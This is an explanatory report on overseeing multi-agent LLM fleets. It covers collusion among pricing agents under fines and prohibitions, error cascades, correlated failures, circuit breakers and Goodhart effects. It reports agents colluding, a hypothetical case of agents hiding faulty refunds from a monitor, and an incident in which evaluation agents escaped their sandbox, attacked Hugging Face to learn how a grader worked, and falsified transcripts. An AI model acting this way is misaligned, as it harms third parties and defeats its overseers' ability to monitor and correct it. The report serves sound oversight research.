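| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

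Enforcement lowered the average tier in all six combinations. The written prohibition had little effect on average, but Grok-4 Fast clearly improved with it and GPT-5 Mini got worse. The six combinations come from only three models, so the results are weaker evidence about other models than one might expect from 90 runs.

The comparison also slightly favours enforcement, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried several versions of the sanctions in this market before fixing one for the final runs, but used only one version of the written prohibition. They collected new runs after fixing the design, which was good practice, but those runs don't show how well a prohibition refined in the same way would have done.

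### Was it the fines or the wording?

Besides changing the firms' profits, the enforced regime sent each firm a notice every round about how it was doing and what to do next, including to "diversify across commodities". The written prohibition stayed the same whatever the firms did. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better instructions. A fair test would add one group that got the notices without fines and another that got fines without notices. While choosing their settings, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied how prominently the notices mentioned fines, but they don't publish those results.

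*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. Two firms run by DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. In one condition, their instructions warned that someone was monitoring the market. In another, a formula reduced their profits when prices stayed too high, but the firms saw only the lower profits. A further condition added a third seller that chose its prices at random. On Garra's index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge.

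| Condition | Average index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning only | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Unannounced penalty | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

An unannounced penalty can evidently work, and a warning alone can have some effect. With only seven runs per condition on one model, the difference between their effects is only suggestive.

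These figures come from firms instructed to avoid anything that undermined profitability. Garra also tested instructions that mentioned risky or aggressive pricing and noted that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Those firms averaged −0.17 with no regulator. A sentence about how to compete had more effect than a warning against misconduct, so not all written instructions are as weak as written prohibitions.

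Penalties failed in two other experiments. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) used a small DeepSeek model to run two competing firms and a "Warden" that could fine them. Collusion, measured by profits on a similar scale, fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, well within the margin of error. The Warden had instructions to keep fines as low as possible, and its fines came to a few percent of profits. Garra's penalties also averaged about 5% by the end, partly because prices had already fallen. But Garra's formula charged more the longer a firm overcharged, so a firm could learn what the high price was costing it. A model that decides on new fines each round may not give such a consistent signal.

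The other failure involved collusion that had already formed. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work. Their rule was to accept work only after seeing its complete log, but the logs were too long for their message channel. A reward for correct verdicts usually favoured accepting work without the complete log. Once both agents had accepted unverified work twice, Cahyono added a 10-point penalty for doing so. The table shows how often both agents still accepted.

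| Model | No penalty | Unexplained penalty | Penalty with an audit message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 83% | 66% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 98% | 86% |

Here the explanation made more difference than the penalty, at least for GPT-6-Luna, but the penalty was mild. A correct verdict earned 10 points, so an agent that accepted sound work without its log would still break even, the same score as for wrongly rejecting it. The test also lasted only four episodes, which gave the agents little time to learn from a lower score, whereas Garra's firms faced the penalty for the whole run.

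A written rule did work on GPT-5.4. In the certification paper's pricing game, an instruction to avoid collusion lowered its average price from $1.55 to $1.47, almost exactly the competitive price. The same instruction made the small DeepSeek model raise its average price from $1.67 to $1.90. DeepSeek's profits fell, so someone who measured only profits might think the instruction had worked, but customers paid more. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that prohibitions do not reliably bind agents under pressure to optimise. That holds for the models they tested, but GPT-5.4, which colluded less to begin with, obeyed the instruction.

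### An easy market to police

The Cournot experiment gave the Oracle unusually good information. The Oracle had access to every firm's output, and its designers knew from the earlier study what collusion would look like. A real competition authority may not see secret discounts or private agreements, and it has to watch for forms of collusion that nobody has described yet.

Even in this market, the tiers can miss collusion. Suppose each firm makes 30 kettles and 30 toasters. The price is $70, the same as under complete division, and each firm earns $1,500, more than the $1,444 it would earn by competing. But the run would count as tier 0 because neither firm specialises or dominates a product. The Oracle might detect that the firms' outputs were identical, but the measure of success doesn't take this into account. Since the notices urged firms to diversify, a lower tier could partly mean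 that they followed that advice. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests more competition, though the fines may account for some of the drop. Prices would show whether the firms competed more, but the main comparison doesn't include them.

Two-seller markets are also the easiest to collude in. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that language-model sellers with a long-term outlook raised prices 36% above the competitive level when there were three of them, 11% when there were four and 3% when there were five. Where a market can take more sellers, as in Garra's last condition, letting them in may reduce collusion more than any system of fines, and nobody has to judge who is guilty.

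### What false accusations cost

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say collusion is deterred when pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that collusion is sanctioned, S is the expected loss from the sanction and Δπ is the gain from colluding. If we treat each round of the kettle example separately, the gain is $356 and the lowest fine is 35% of $1,800, or $630. Colluding is then unprofitable if the chance of a fine is above about 57%. If the fine is the full $1,800, the chance only has to exceed 20%.

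This assumes that competing firms are never fined. Suppose colluding firms pay the 35% fine in 70% of rounds, which leaves them $1,359 on average. If competing firms wrongly pay it in 17% of rounds, they keep about the same amount, so they have no financial reason to keep competing. False accusations therefore weaken deterrence as well as hurting innocent firms. Raising the fine without improving the evidence increases the harm from each mistake.

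The designers set the Oracle's thresholds to miss some violations rather than wrongly accuse firms that were competing, but they don't report how often it erred. Across the 90 runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines. It suspended firms 12 times and refused 244 other requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern hadn't lasted long enough. At least one sanction occurred in 81 runs. Since 43 runs ended in the mild tier, at least 34 of those must have included a warning or a fine. We can't tell from the published totals whether early sanctions stopped collusion in these runs or the Oracle accused firms that weren't colluding.

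Innocent firms may look guilty for ordinary reasons. If the production costs were $30 and $70 instead of $40 and $50, competition alone would leave each product to the firm that could make it for less. Firm 1 would make 70 kettles at a price of $65, and firm 2 couldn't match that price without a loss. Concentration would be 1, above the 0.65 limit for relief, so a firm fined by mistake could not get relief while it competed normally. The certification paper raises the same concern about real markets, where high prices and stable shares can have innocent causes. A regulator therefore needs to know firms' costs. The experimenters set these costs themselves, but a real authority would have to estimate them.

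### Blocking a single action

The evidence from single agents is more straightforward, because a program can often check one action before it takes effect. In *SOCpilot* (2026), two models planned responses to 200 computer security incidents, with and without a written policy. The policy slightly reduced gpt-5.2's violations but greatly increased claude-sonnet-4-6's. All the violations involved actions that needed someone's approval. A fixed program that removed unapproved actions lowered the risk without reducing how much of the task the models covered.

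Written policies helped much more in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden tool calls in over 98% of the risky test cases without a written policy and in 13 to 15% with one. The benefit of adding an outside check depended on its accuracy. A model trained as a guard reduced the rate to about 8%, but untrained guards let through 10 to 17%, hardly better than the written policy alone. One of them, GPT-6-luna, also rejected 15 to 19% of harmless cases.

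An outside check has a clearer advantage when it can look up facts that the agent lacks. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gave agents an organisation's general rules but not the facts needed to apply them. The rules cut violations from 95% to 41% of risky cases, but models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still broke the rules in 25% of cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 85%. For example, a refund agent told never to pay a blocked account can't obey without access to the list of blocked accounts, but the payment system can check the list before each payment.

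### Rules that agents can't follow

Cahyono's agents were breaking a rule they could follow only by rejecting everything, because no complete log would fit through the channel. Telling them the reward had stopped didn't end the collusion, which continued in 56 to 100% of episodes, depending on the model. Erasing both agents' memories did end it, but they also lost everything else they had learned.

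Removing the length limit worked better. Once colluding agents could read the full logs, they accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, without anyone having to catch or punish them first. Agents whose memories Cahyono had erased never accepted it. If the refund agents keep paying claims without the required photograph, the retailer should therefore check whether customers can upload one before reducing the agents' approval limits.

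## How do errors spread as agents multiply, and what stops them?

A fleet can fail even if every agent in it follows its rules. Suppose the retailer adds returns agents, which record the goods that customers send back. A refund agent provisionally approves a claim, then pays it once a returns agent has marked the kettle as received. If the parcel's tracking record is missing, the returns agent takes the provisional approval as a sign that the kettle arrived. Both agents pass their tests because the testers give each one accurate information about what the other has done, but when the agents work together, they pay customers who have sent nothing back.

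Telukunta and colleagues write the risk of a group as a sum:

R_group = Σ R_i + Σ φ(i,j) + higher-order terms

R_i is the risk from agent i alone, and φ(i,j) is the extra risk from the way agents i and j affect each other. φ can be negative, for example when one agent catches another's mistakes. The last term covers effects that need three or more agents. Testing agents one at a time measures only the R_i terms.

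A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 agents have 45 and 1,000 have 499,500. Risk won't usually grow that fast, because most pairs never interact. If each of the 1,000 agents works with four others, only 2,000 pairs have a direct link. But shared resources add indirect links, and a single database that all 1,000 agents read and write connects every pair. Telukunta and colleagues therefore want each workflow to declare the stores and channels it shares, and would block deployment of any workflow with undeclared links. Such a register would show where to look for φ, though it wouldn't measure it.

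### How far one failure goes

The branching factor, k, is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. If k is below 1, the average total from one initial failure is

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

That makes 2 failures at k = 0.5 and 20 at k = 0.95. Raising k to 0.975 doubles the total to 40. When k is above 1, each generation of failures is on average larger than the last, until the fleet runs out of agents to affect or someone intervenes. Telukunta and colleagues set a design target of k < 1 under the worst expected load.

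The retailer could estimate k from its records if it could trace what caused each failure, though few tools exist for monitoring interactions. If earlier failures caused 190 of 200 failures and the other 10 arose on their own, k would be about 190/200, or 0.95.

A record with few large cascades is weak evidence that k is low. If further failures follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, 39% of failures at k = 0.95 cause no others. The average cascade size is 20 because a few cascades are very large. Telukunta and colleagues recommend watching the distribution of cascade sizes, since a growing number of large ones can be a warning even while the average looks acceptable. They also suggest that k in busy fleets drifts towards 1 without anyone intending it. They take this idea from the physics of avalanches and offer no measurements of it in agents.

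### Do agents pass on errors or correct them?

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models how a false claim spreads among agents that read one another's messages. In each round, an agent that believes the claim has a chance β of convincing each agent that reads its output, and a chance δ of dropping the claim. A believer holds the claim for about 1/δ rounds. While the claim is still rare, a believer with m readers convinces roughly βm/δ of them. This quantity is the branching factor again.

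For an uneven network, the model replaces m with ρ, the spectral radius of the table of who reads whom. This works like an average number of readers that gives extra weight to well-connected agents. The claim grows at first if

βρ > δ

Suppose β is 5%. In a group of ten agents that all read one another, ρ is 9, so agents must drop the claim at a rate above 45% per round to stop it from growing. If nine of the agents exchange messages only with the tenth agent, ρ is 3 and the required rate is 15%. In separate groups of three, the required rate is 10%.

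Xie and colleagues planted a false claim in teams of language-model agents and counted how many repeated or relied on it. They then fitted β and δ to the results.

| Arrangement | β | δ | Agents holding the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central hub | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Layers | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layers with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Decentralised | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

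The agents almost never dropped the claim once they had accepted it. The close fit of the curves is less impressive, because two of the model's parameters could be adjusted separately for each arrangement. When messages only move forward along a chain, ρ is 0 and the growth test predicts no growth, even though a claim can still pass from the first agent to the last.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that agents corrected one another instead. They ran 500 chains in which each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. In chains of three, the score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The chains mixed three models that hallucinate at different rates, so part of the change may depend on which model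 answered last.

Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the mistakes the models made by themselves, many of which another model could recognise, while Xie and colleagues followed one planted claim. A team might remove most of its ordinary mistakes and still pass on one that looks plausible to every member, so a low average error rate doesn't show that k is low for the errors that matter.

### Contaminated memory

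An error in a shared store can keep spreading long after an agent writes it there. In Telukunta and colleagues' example of the harmless login, one agent writes a false alarm to a store that the others consult, and they lock accounts and quarantine devices in response. In a second scenario, a purchasing agent reads a supplier's document containing hidden instructions and writes false entries into the shared memory, so the attacker needs to fool only one agent directly.

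Suppose four refund agents an hour read a false entry, and 5% of readers write a new entry based on it. If entries last ten hours, each false entry produces an average of k = 10 × 4 × 0.05 = 2 more, and the error spreads. If entries expire after four hours, k falls to 0.8, and one false entry leads to an average of five in total, including the original. The drawback is that useful entries also expire.

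Telukunta and colleagues propose expiry dates, limits on who may write to the store, and labels recording where each entry came from. The labels matter most during a clean-up, because deleting the original entry doesn't remove the conclusions that other agents have already drawn from it. The retailer can find those conclusions only if each entry lists its sources.

Xie and colleagues built a similar control for messages. Their software records where each claim came from as agents exchange them and intervenes when a harmful one begins to spread, without changing which agents talk to each other. It prevented the final spread of errors in at least 89% of runs. This is stronger evidence than most controls in this area have. But the software still has to judge whether a claim is true, which it can't tell from the claim's origin alone, and true claims spread through the same channels.

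### When copies fail together

Agents can also fail at the same time without passing errors to each other, as when one phrase triggers the same failure in every copy of a model. The logs might look like a cascade, but cutting the links between agents wouldn't help.

Correlated errors also weaken voting and review. If n agents are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is r, their average forecast is worth about as much as that of

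n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent agents. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured r at 0.68 for agents built on the same model, so ten of them are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding agents barely helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/r. A hundred would be worth about 1.5. The ten agents together got 67.6% of questions right, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone, though that difference is within the margin of error.

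Agents built on different models did somewhat better. Their errors had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them are equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters, and adding more agents with the same correlation could not raise that figure above 2.5.

Other measurements show that models from different companies make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. These correlations probably overstate the models' shared flaws, because some outcomes are unpredictable. Three perfect forecasters would all give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, so their errors would match exactly. Some models may also have seen some of the answers in training.

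*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time when both were wrong. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes, but a second model may miss a larger share of them.

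### What the figure of 17.2 measures

Designers often cite two numbers to justify a central checker. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu (2026) write that uncoordinated agents can amplify errors up to 17-fold, and that central checking limits the amplification to about 4.4-fold. They don't specify which errors. They credit the numbers to a catalogue of agent failures by Cemri and colleagues, but the numbers match those of a different study, which compared ways of organising agents and measured how performance changed.

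The current version of that scaling study covers 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The tasks came from six test suites covering web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line work. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the newest in the main experiment date from 2025. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same average budget of 4,800 tokens per trial.

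In the table, "relative error" is the team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, calculated here from the average success rates. The last column lists the widely quoted figures.

| Arrangement | How it works | Success | Relative error | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does the whole task | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Three agents work alone, and their results are joined without comparison | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
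| Decentralised | Three agents debate for three rounds | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A coordinator directs three agents and checks their work | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus some messages between the agents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are for *trace-level* amplification, the extra work caused by coordination failures, which the study estimates from the agents' token logs. The study puts *task-level* amplification, which is the relative error, at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, slightly above what the averages imply.

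Independent agents couldn't have failed 17 times as often as a single agent. A single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that always failed would have failed only 1.87 times as often. The trace-level factor is also hard to interpret as extra work. Independent agents used just 58% more tokens than a single agent, and the study recorded no coordination failures among them, since they had nothing to coordinate. The factor didn't significantly predict success once the study controlled for other measures.

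The task mattered far more than these factors suggest. On financial analysis, where agents could research separate parts of a question, central coordination raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. On Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the last, every team did worse than a single agent. The single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, the best team 34.6%, and independent agents 17.0%. The study's most robust finding is that extra agents add little once one agent can solve about 45% of the tasks.

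These results provide little evidence about large fleets of agents, because most teams had three working agents and the largest had nine. Two of the six test suites also used only 20 tasks each. A formula fitted to the results chose the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing. However, it predicted that the hybrid would always win with three newer models, and the hybrid did not win with any of them.

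### Can amplification exceed the number of agents?

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives a limit on amplification. Suppose n agents each do one part of a job, each part goes wrong with probability p, and one bad part spoils the whole. If errors are independent, the job fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Dividing by p gives the amplification:

A = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / p ≤ n

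The limit holds because the chance that at least one part goes wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, np. If a checker catches a fraction d of the errors, the limit drops to n(1 − d). In Banu's example, three agents each write part of a software change, with a 10% error rate each. The change fails 27.1% of the time, so A is 2.71. A reviewer who catches half the errors reduces the failure rate to about 14.3% and A to 1.43.

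For teams of three, the limit is 3, so 17.2 would exceed it if the two quantities were the same. Banu warns against putting the study's numbers into the formula and uses them only to support ranking independent teams above centralised ones. But he describes the numbers as the ratio of the team's error rate to a single agent's. The study's current version calls that ratio task-level amplification, and 17.2 isn't that ratio.

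Even the task-level figure of 1.18 doesn't test the theorem, because the scaling study compares a team to a single agent doing the whole task, while Banu compares a team to a single agent doing one part. A single agent doing all three parts of the software change, with the same 10% error rate on each, would also fail 27.1% of the time, so the amplification of 2.71 comes from the size of the job, not from dividing it among agents.

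The theorem is more useful as an argument for checking. As long as every cascade starts with some agent's own error, the chance that anything goes wrong stays below np, however far errors spread afterwards. The spread, which k describes, determines how much goes wrong. The theorem does not cover the refund and returns agents. Each does its own part as specified, so p could be zero when they are tested separately, yet the retailer still pays for kettles it never got back.

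### Slowing, separating and varying agents

Telukunta and colleagues propose several ways to limit cascading errors but don't test any of them on a running fleet of agents. The arithmetic still indicates what effect to expect from each.

A rate limit lowers k by reducing how many agents a faulty one can reach before someone corrects it. If a faulty agent sends 30 messages an hour, 5% of them mislead the recipient, and a correction takes an hour, k is 1.5. A limit of 12 messages an hour lowers it to 0.6. The limit would also slow warnings, so the retailer should exempt them.

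Isolation cells divide the fleet into groups that can't affect one another. They are based on percolation theory, which studies when scattered links join into a connected whole. In a large random network, failures stay in small clusters if agents have, on average, fewer than one link that would transmit a failure. Above one, a single cluster contains about 18% of the network at an average of 1.1 links, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2. A modest increase in traffic can therefore turn a local failure into a fleet-wide one. Real fleets aren't random, and a few very well-connected agents can lower the threshold.

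Dividing 1,000 agents into 20 cells of 50 reduces the number of pairs that can interact from 499,500 to 24,500 and limits any cascade to 50 agents. Telukunta and colleagues argue that this limit holds whatever happens inside a cell, but this requires that nothing crosses between cells. If all 20 cells read the same store, a false entry can reach every agent, and if they all use the same model, they can fail together even with no link between them. Cells also stop useful findings from spreading, and such findings produced much of the benefit of the shared store that Qi and colleagues tested.

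Using different models addresses the failures that cells can't contain, but it can reduce accuracy. In the scaling study, centrally coordinated teams with mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated gained about two points. The retailer might therefore keep its best model for refunds and use a different one to check them.

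The retailer should test whether the second model makes different mistakes from the first. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families can overstate a system's diversity. If two checkers each miss 10% of bad refunds independently, 1% get past both. If they tend to miss the same ones, as many as 10% could. The retailer can measure the overlap by giving both checkers the same known errors and counting how many both miss.

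### What happened when markets stopped trading

A circuit breaker halts or isolates part of a system when a measured quantity crosses a limit. Little evidence exists on how well breakers work for language-model agents, but stock markets, where much of the trading is done by programs reacting to other programs, have used them for decades.

On 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Regulators described a feedback loop between trading programs. One investor's program was selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts at a pace set to 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast-trading firms bought contracts and traded them among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Others have disputed how much the program contributed to the crash.

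The futures exchange had a circuit breaker triggered by trades that were about to push the price too far in one step. At 2:45 p.m. it paused trading in these contracts for five seconds, a long time for programs that react in thousandths of a second. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price soon began to rise. The timing suggests that the pause helped, although we can't know what would have happened without it. But it covered only the futures. Many individual shares went on falling, and some traded for a penny.

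China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker for stocks in January 2016. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index hit both limits. On 7 January, it hit both within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

The regulator blamed a "magnet effect". Once the index had fallen by 5%, anyone who waited to sell risked being locked in until the next day, so traders rushed to sell before the market closed. The breaker had created positive feedback, because each sale brought the closure nearer and gave others a reason to hurry. Bad economic news was also pushing prices down that week, so the rule may not have caused all of the fall.

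The gap between the two limits probably mattered. US markets now pause for 15 minutes after a 7% fall and again at 13%, and close for the day only at 20%. In March 2020, prices hit the first limit on four days and never reached the second. Traders who resumed selling after the 7% pause were still far from the limit that would stop them from selling for the rest of the day.

### A trigger for the refund fleet

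The hourly refund total would be a poor trigger for a breaker. A kettle recall would also raise it, and it can stay normal while a false entry spreads through the shared store. The retailer should measure spread more directly, for example by counting the agents that rely on the same unverified claim or by estimating k from recent failures.

The trigger also has to allow for growth during the delay. Suppose the number of wrong refunds doubles every ten minutes, the count is ten minutes old, and stopping the agents takes another ten. By the time the agents stop, there will be four times as many wrong refunds as the count showed. If the retailer can tolerate 80 wrong refunds, the breaker has to trip when the count reaches 20.

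A breaker set to trip early raises more false alarms. If a real cascade begins in one hour out of 1,000, and the breaker trips by mistake in 1% of ordinary hours, there will be about ten false halts for every real one. Staff may then start to override it. A mild first response makes false alarms less disruptive. The breaker could isolate one cell or hold payments above $50, and stop the whole fleet only if the count kept rising.

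Nobody should gain by submitting a claim just before a halt. If the retailer cancelled all pending claims when the breaker tripped, customers' agents would hurry to submit claims whenever a halt looked likely, and that rush could trip the breaker. If claims keep their place in the queue and customers lose only time, their agents have much less reason to rush.

The halt must cover every route the error can take. If the retailer paused its refund agents while its returns agents kept copying a false entry, it would repeat the mistake of 2010, when futures trading stopped but share prices kept falling. A fixed waiting time isn't enough to justify a restart. When China's market reopened after 15 minutes, the same sellers were still waiting. The retailer should first remove the false entry and everything derived from it, then restart one cell and check that the error doesn't come back before restarting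 the others.

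## What happens when agents adapt to the regulator?

China's market regulator believed that traders sold faster because they knew where the circuit breaker would trip. Unlike the air in a room controlled by a thermostat, AI agents can also learn what a regulator measures and change their behaviour in response, as can the customers and fraudsters who deal with them.

An agent can adapt without understanding the regulator. Training that penalises an agent for setting off alarms reinforces any behaviour that avoids them, whether good conduct or concealment. An agent with a memory can record which actions triggered warnings. Even if no agent learns anything, a retailer that keeps the agents with the fewest recorded violations will tend to keep those whose violations its monitor misses.

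### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 discussion of monetary economics, Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. The usual version today is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

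*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains four mechanisms behind the law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished a year earlier.

| Variant | What goes wrong | In the refund fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure contains noise, so the best scores are partly luck | The agent with the fewest complaints this month also had the easiest customers |
| Extremal | The measure tracks the goal only within the usual range | Quick replies please customers until agents reply without reading the complaint |
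| Causal | The measure and the goal share a cause, so changing one leaves the other alone | Careful agents write longer explanations, but making agents write more doesn't make them careful |
| Adversarial | Someone manipulates the measure | An agent files complaints as "general enquiries", which nobody counts |

A better measure can reduce the first three problems, but an adversary will adapt to it too. For this reason, *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that the adversarial cases depend on how both the regulator and the agent behave.

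How much harm a flawed measure does depends on its errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the model

M = G + ξ

where M is the measured score, G the true value and ξ the error. Suppose G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of any unusually high score is then real, so an agent that scores 10 points above average is probably about 5 points better than average. Choosing the top scorer still makes sense, although the retailer will be a little disappointed.

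The result changes if extreme errors are much more common than extreme merit. The paper shows that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. An agent that has found a loophole might score far higher than any honest agent could, and a retailer that copied its top-scoring agent would copy the loophole too.

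### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that past data alone can't show what a new policy will do, because people's past behaviour was partly a response to the old policy. A relation observed before a rule may vanish once the rule acts on it.

Suppose the retailer's agents paid 1,000 wrong refunds last month, 700 of them on claims between $50 and $100. The retailer starts requiring a photograph for claims above $50. This rule would have stopped 90% of those 700, so the retailer expects wrong refunds to fall to 370. But fraud rings submitted 500 of the 700, and they respond by splitting each claim into two of $50 or less. The rule stops 180 of the other 200, but the rings now collect 1,000 small refunds. Wrong refunds rise to 1,320, and the rings take as much money as before.

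A trial would help, but its results could also mislead the retailer. If the retailer tried the rule on a random tenth of claims, the rings might not bother to change their methods until the rule applied to every claim.

The same criticism applies to the gain of the refund loop. The program assumes that lowering the approval limit by $1 reduces the hourly total by $50. If fraudsters respond to lower limits by splitting claims, the same cut might reduce the total by only $10. The loop's gain would then drop from 0.5 to 0.1, and corrections would become much slower even though the program had not changed.

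### When the loop reports success

Suppose a monitor flags refunds that lack evidence, and each flag lowers an agent's performance score. The agents keep notes and discover that the monitor ignores payments labelled "goodwill". The retailer has set its program to raise the approval limit by $10 after any week in which the number of flags falls.

| Week | Wrong refunds | Share flagged | Flags | Missed | Approval limit |
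|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 | $100 |
| 2 | 120 | 50% | 60 | 60 | $100 |
| 3 | 150 | 30% | 45 | 105 | $110 |
| 4 | 200 | 15% | 30 | 170 | $120 |

Flags have fallen by more than 60% even though wrong refunds have doubled. The number of flags is y = s × h, where h is the number of wrong refunds and s is the share the monitor catches. Flags fell because s shrank by a larger factor than h grew. The program treats any fall in y as a fall in h and raises the agents' limit, which lets them pay out more by mistake. The agents' adaptation has therefore turned the retailer's negative feedback loop into a positive one.

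Studying the flags more closely won't reveal this, so the retailer needs a separate estimate of s. In week 4 it could plant 40 wrong refunds among the real ones. If the monitor flags 6 of them, s is about 15%, and 30 flags imply about 200 wrong refunds.

That works only if the planted refunds resemble the ones agents now make. If none of the planted refunds carried the goodwill label, the monitor would flag about 32 of the 40, and the retailer would conclude that wrong refunds had fallen to about 38. Randomly sampling all payments, including goodwill payments, is slower but doesn't require guessing how the agents have adapted.

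### Making the regulator part of the system

In the 1970s, the physicist Heinz von Foerster proposed second-order cybernetics, the cybernetics of observing systems. It treats the observer as part of the system under study, because observing and correcting a system changes it. For example, the retailer's monitor helped create the goodwill payments that it then did not count.

In practice, this means building a feedback loop around the regulator. The retailer would measure what share of planted errors its monitor catches, how long a real problem lasts before someone corrects it, and how often an alert leads to action. If the catch rate fell below a set minimum, the retailer would retrain or replace the monitor. It could also make a simple improvement to the program by raising the approval limit only when flags fall and the catch rate holds steady.

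A stop drill tests whether the switch works. The retailer should also stage a realistic incident, without telling the staff on duty, to find out whether they would decide to use the switch.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

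The agents got around these restrictions, set up an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for the research organisation METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They attribute about 95% of the agents to an unreleased research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

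The trouble started with tasks that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would also check their transcripts to see how they got each flag. They spent days looking for a way to fool this grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not check the transcripts, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

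Agents can adapt to a regulator that doesn't exist. If a designer publishes a rule, or lets agents find an old version of it, the agents can change their behaviour even when nobody enforces the rule, and not always for the better.

The attack is also relevant to a prediction in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which left adversarial Goodhart effects out of its analysis because the models of the time weren't capable of them, but suggested that later models might be. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed an interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsifications they found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, by contrast, states that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors read. The two statements may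 refer to different logs.

### The incident as a feedback loop

OpenAI's evaluation measured whether agents produced the right flag, while separate security tools checked for unusual activity on its network. OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. This mattered because the reasoning was often explicit. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and that the goal was still a solution.

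The security tools and staff did pick up signals.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or grasp its significance |
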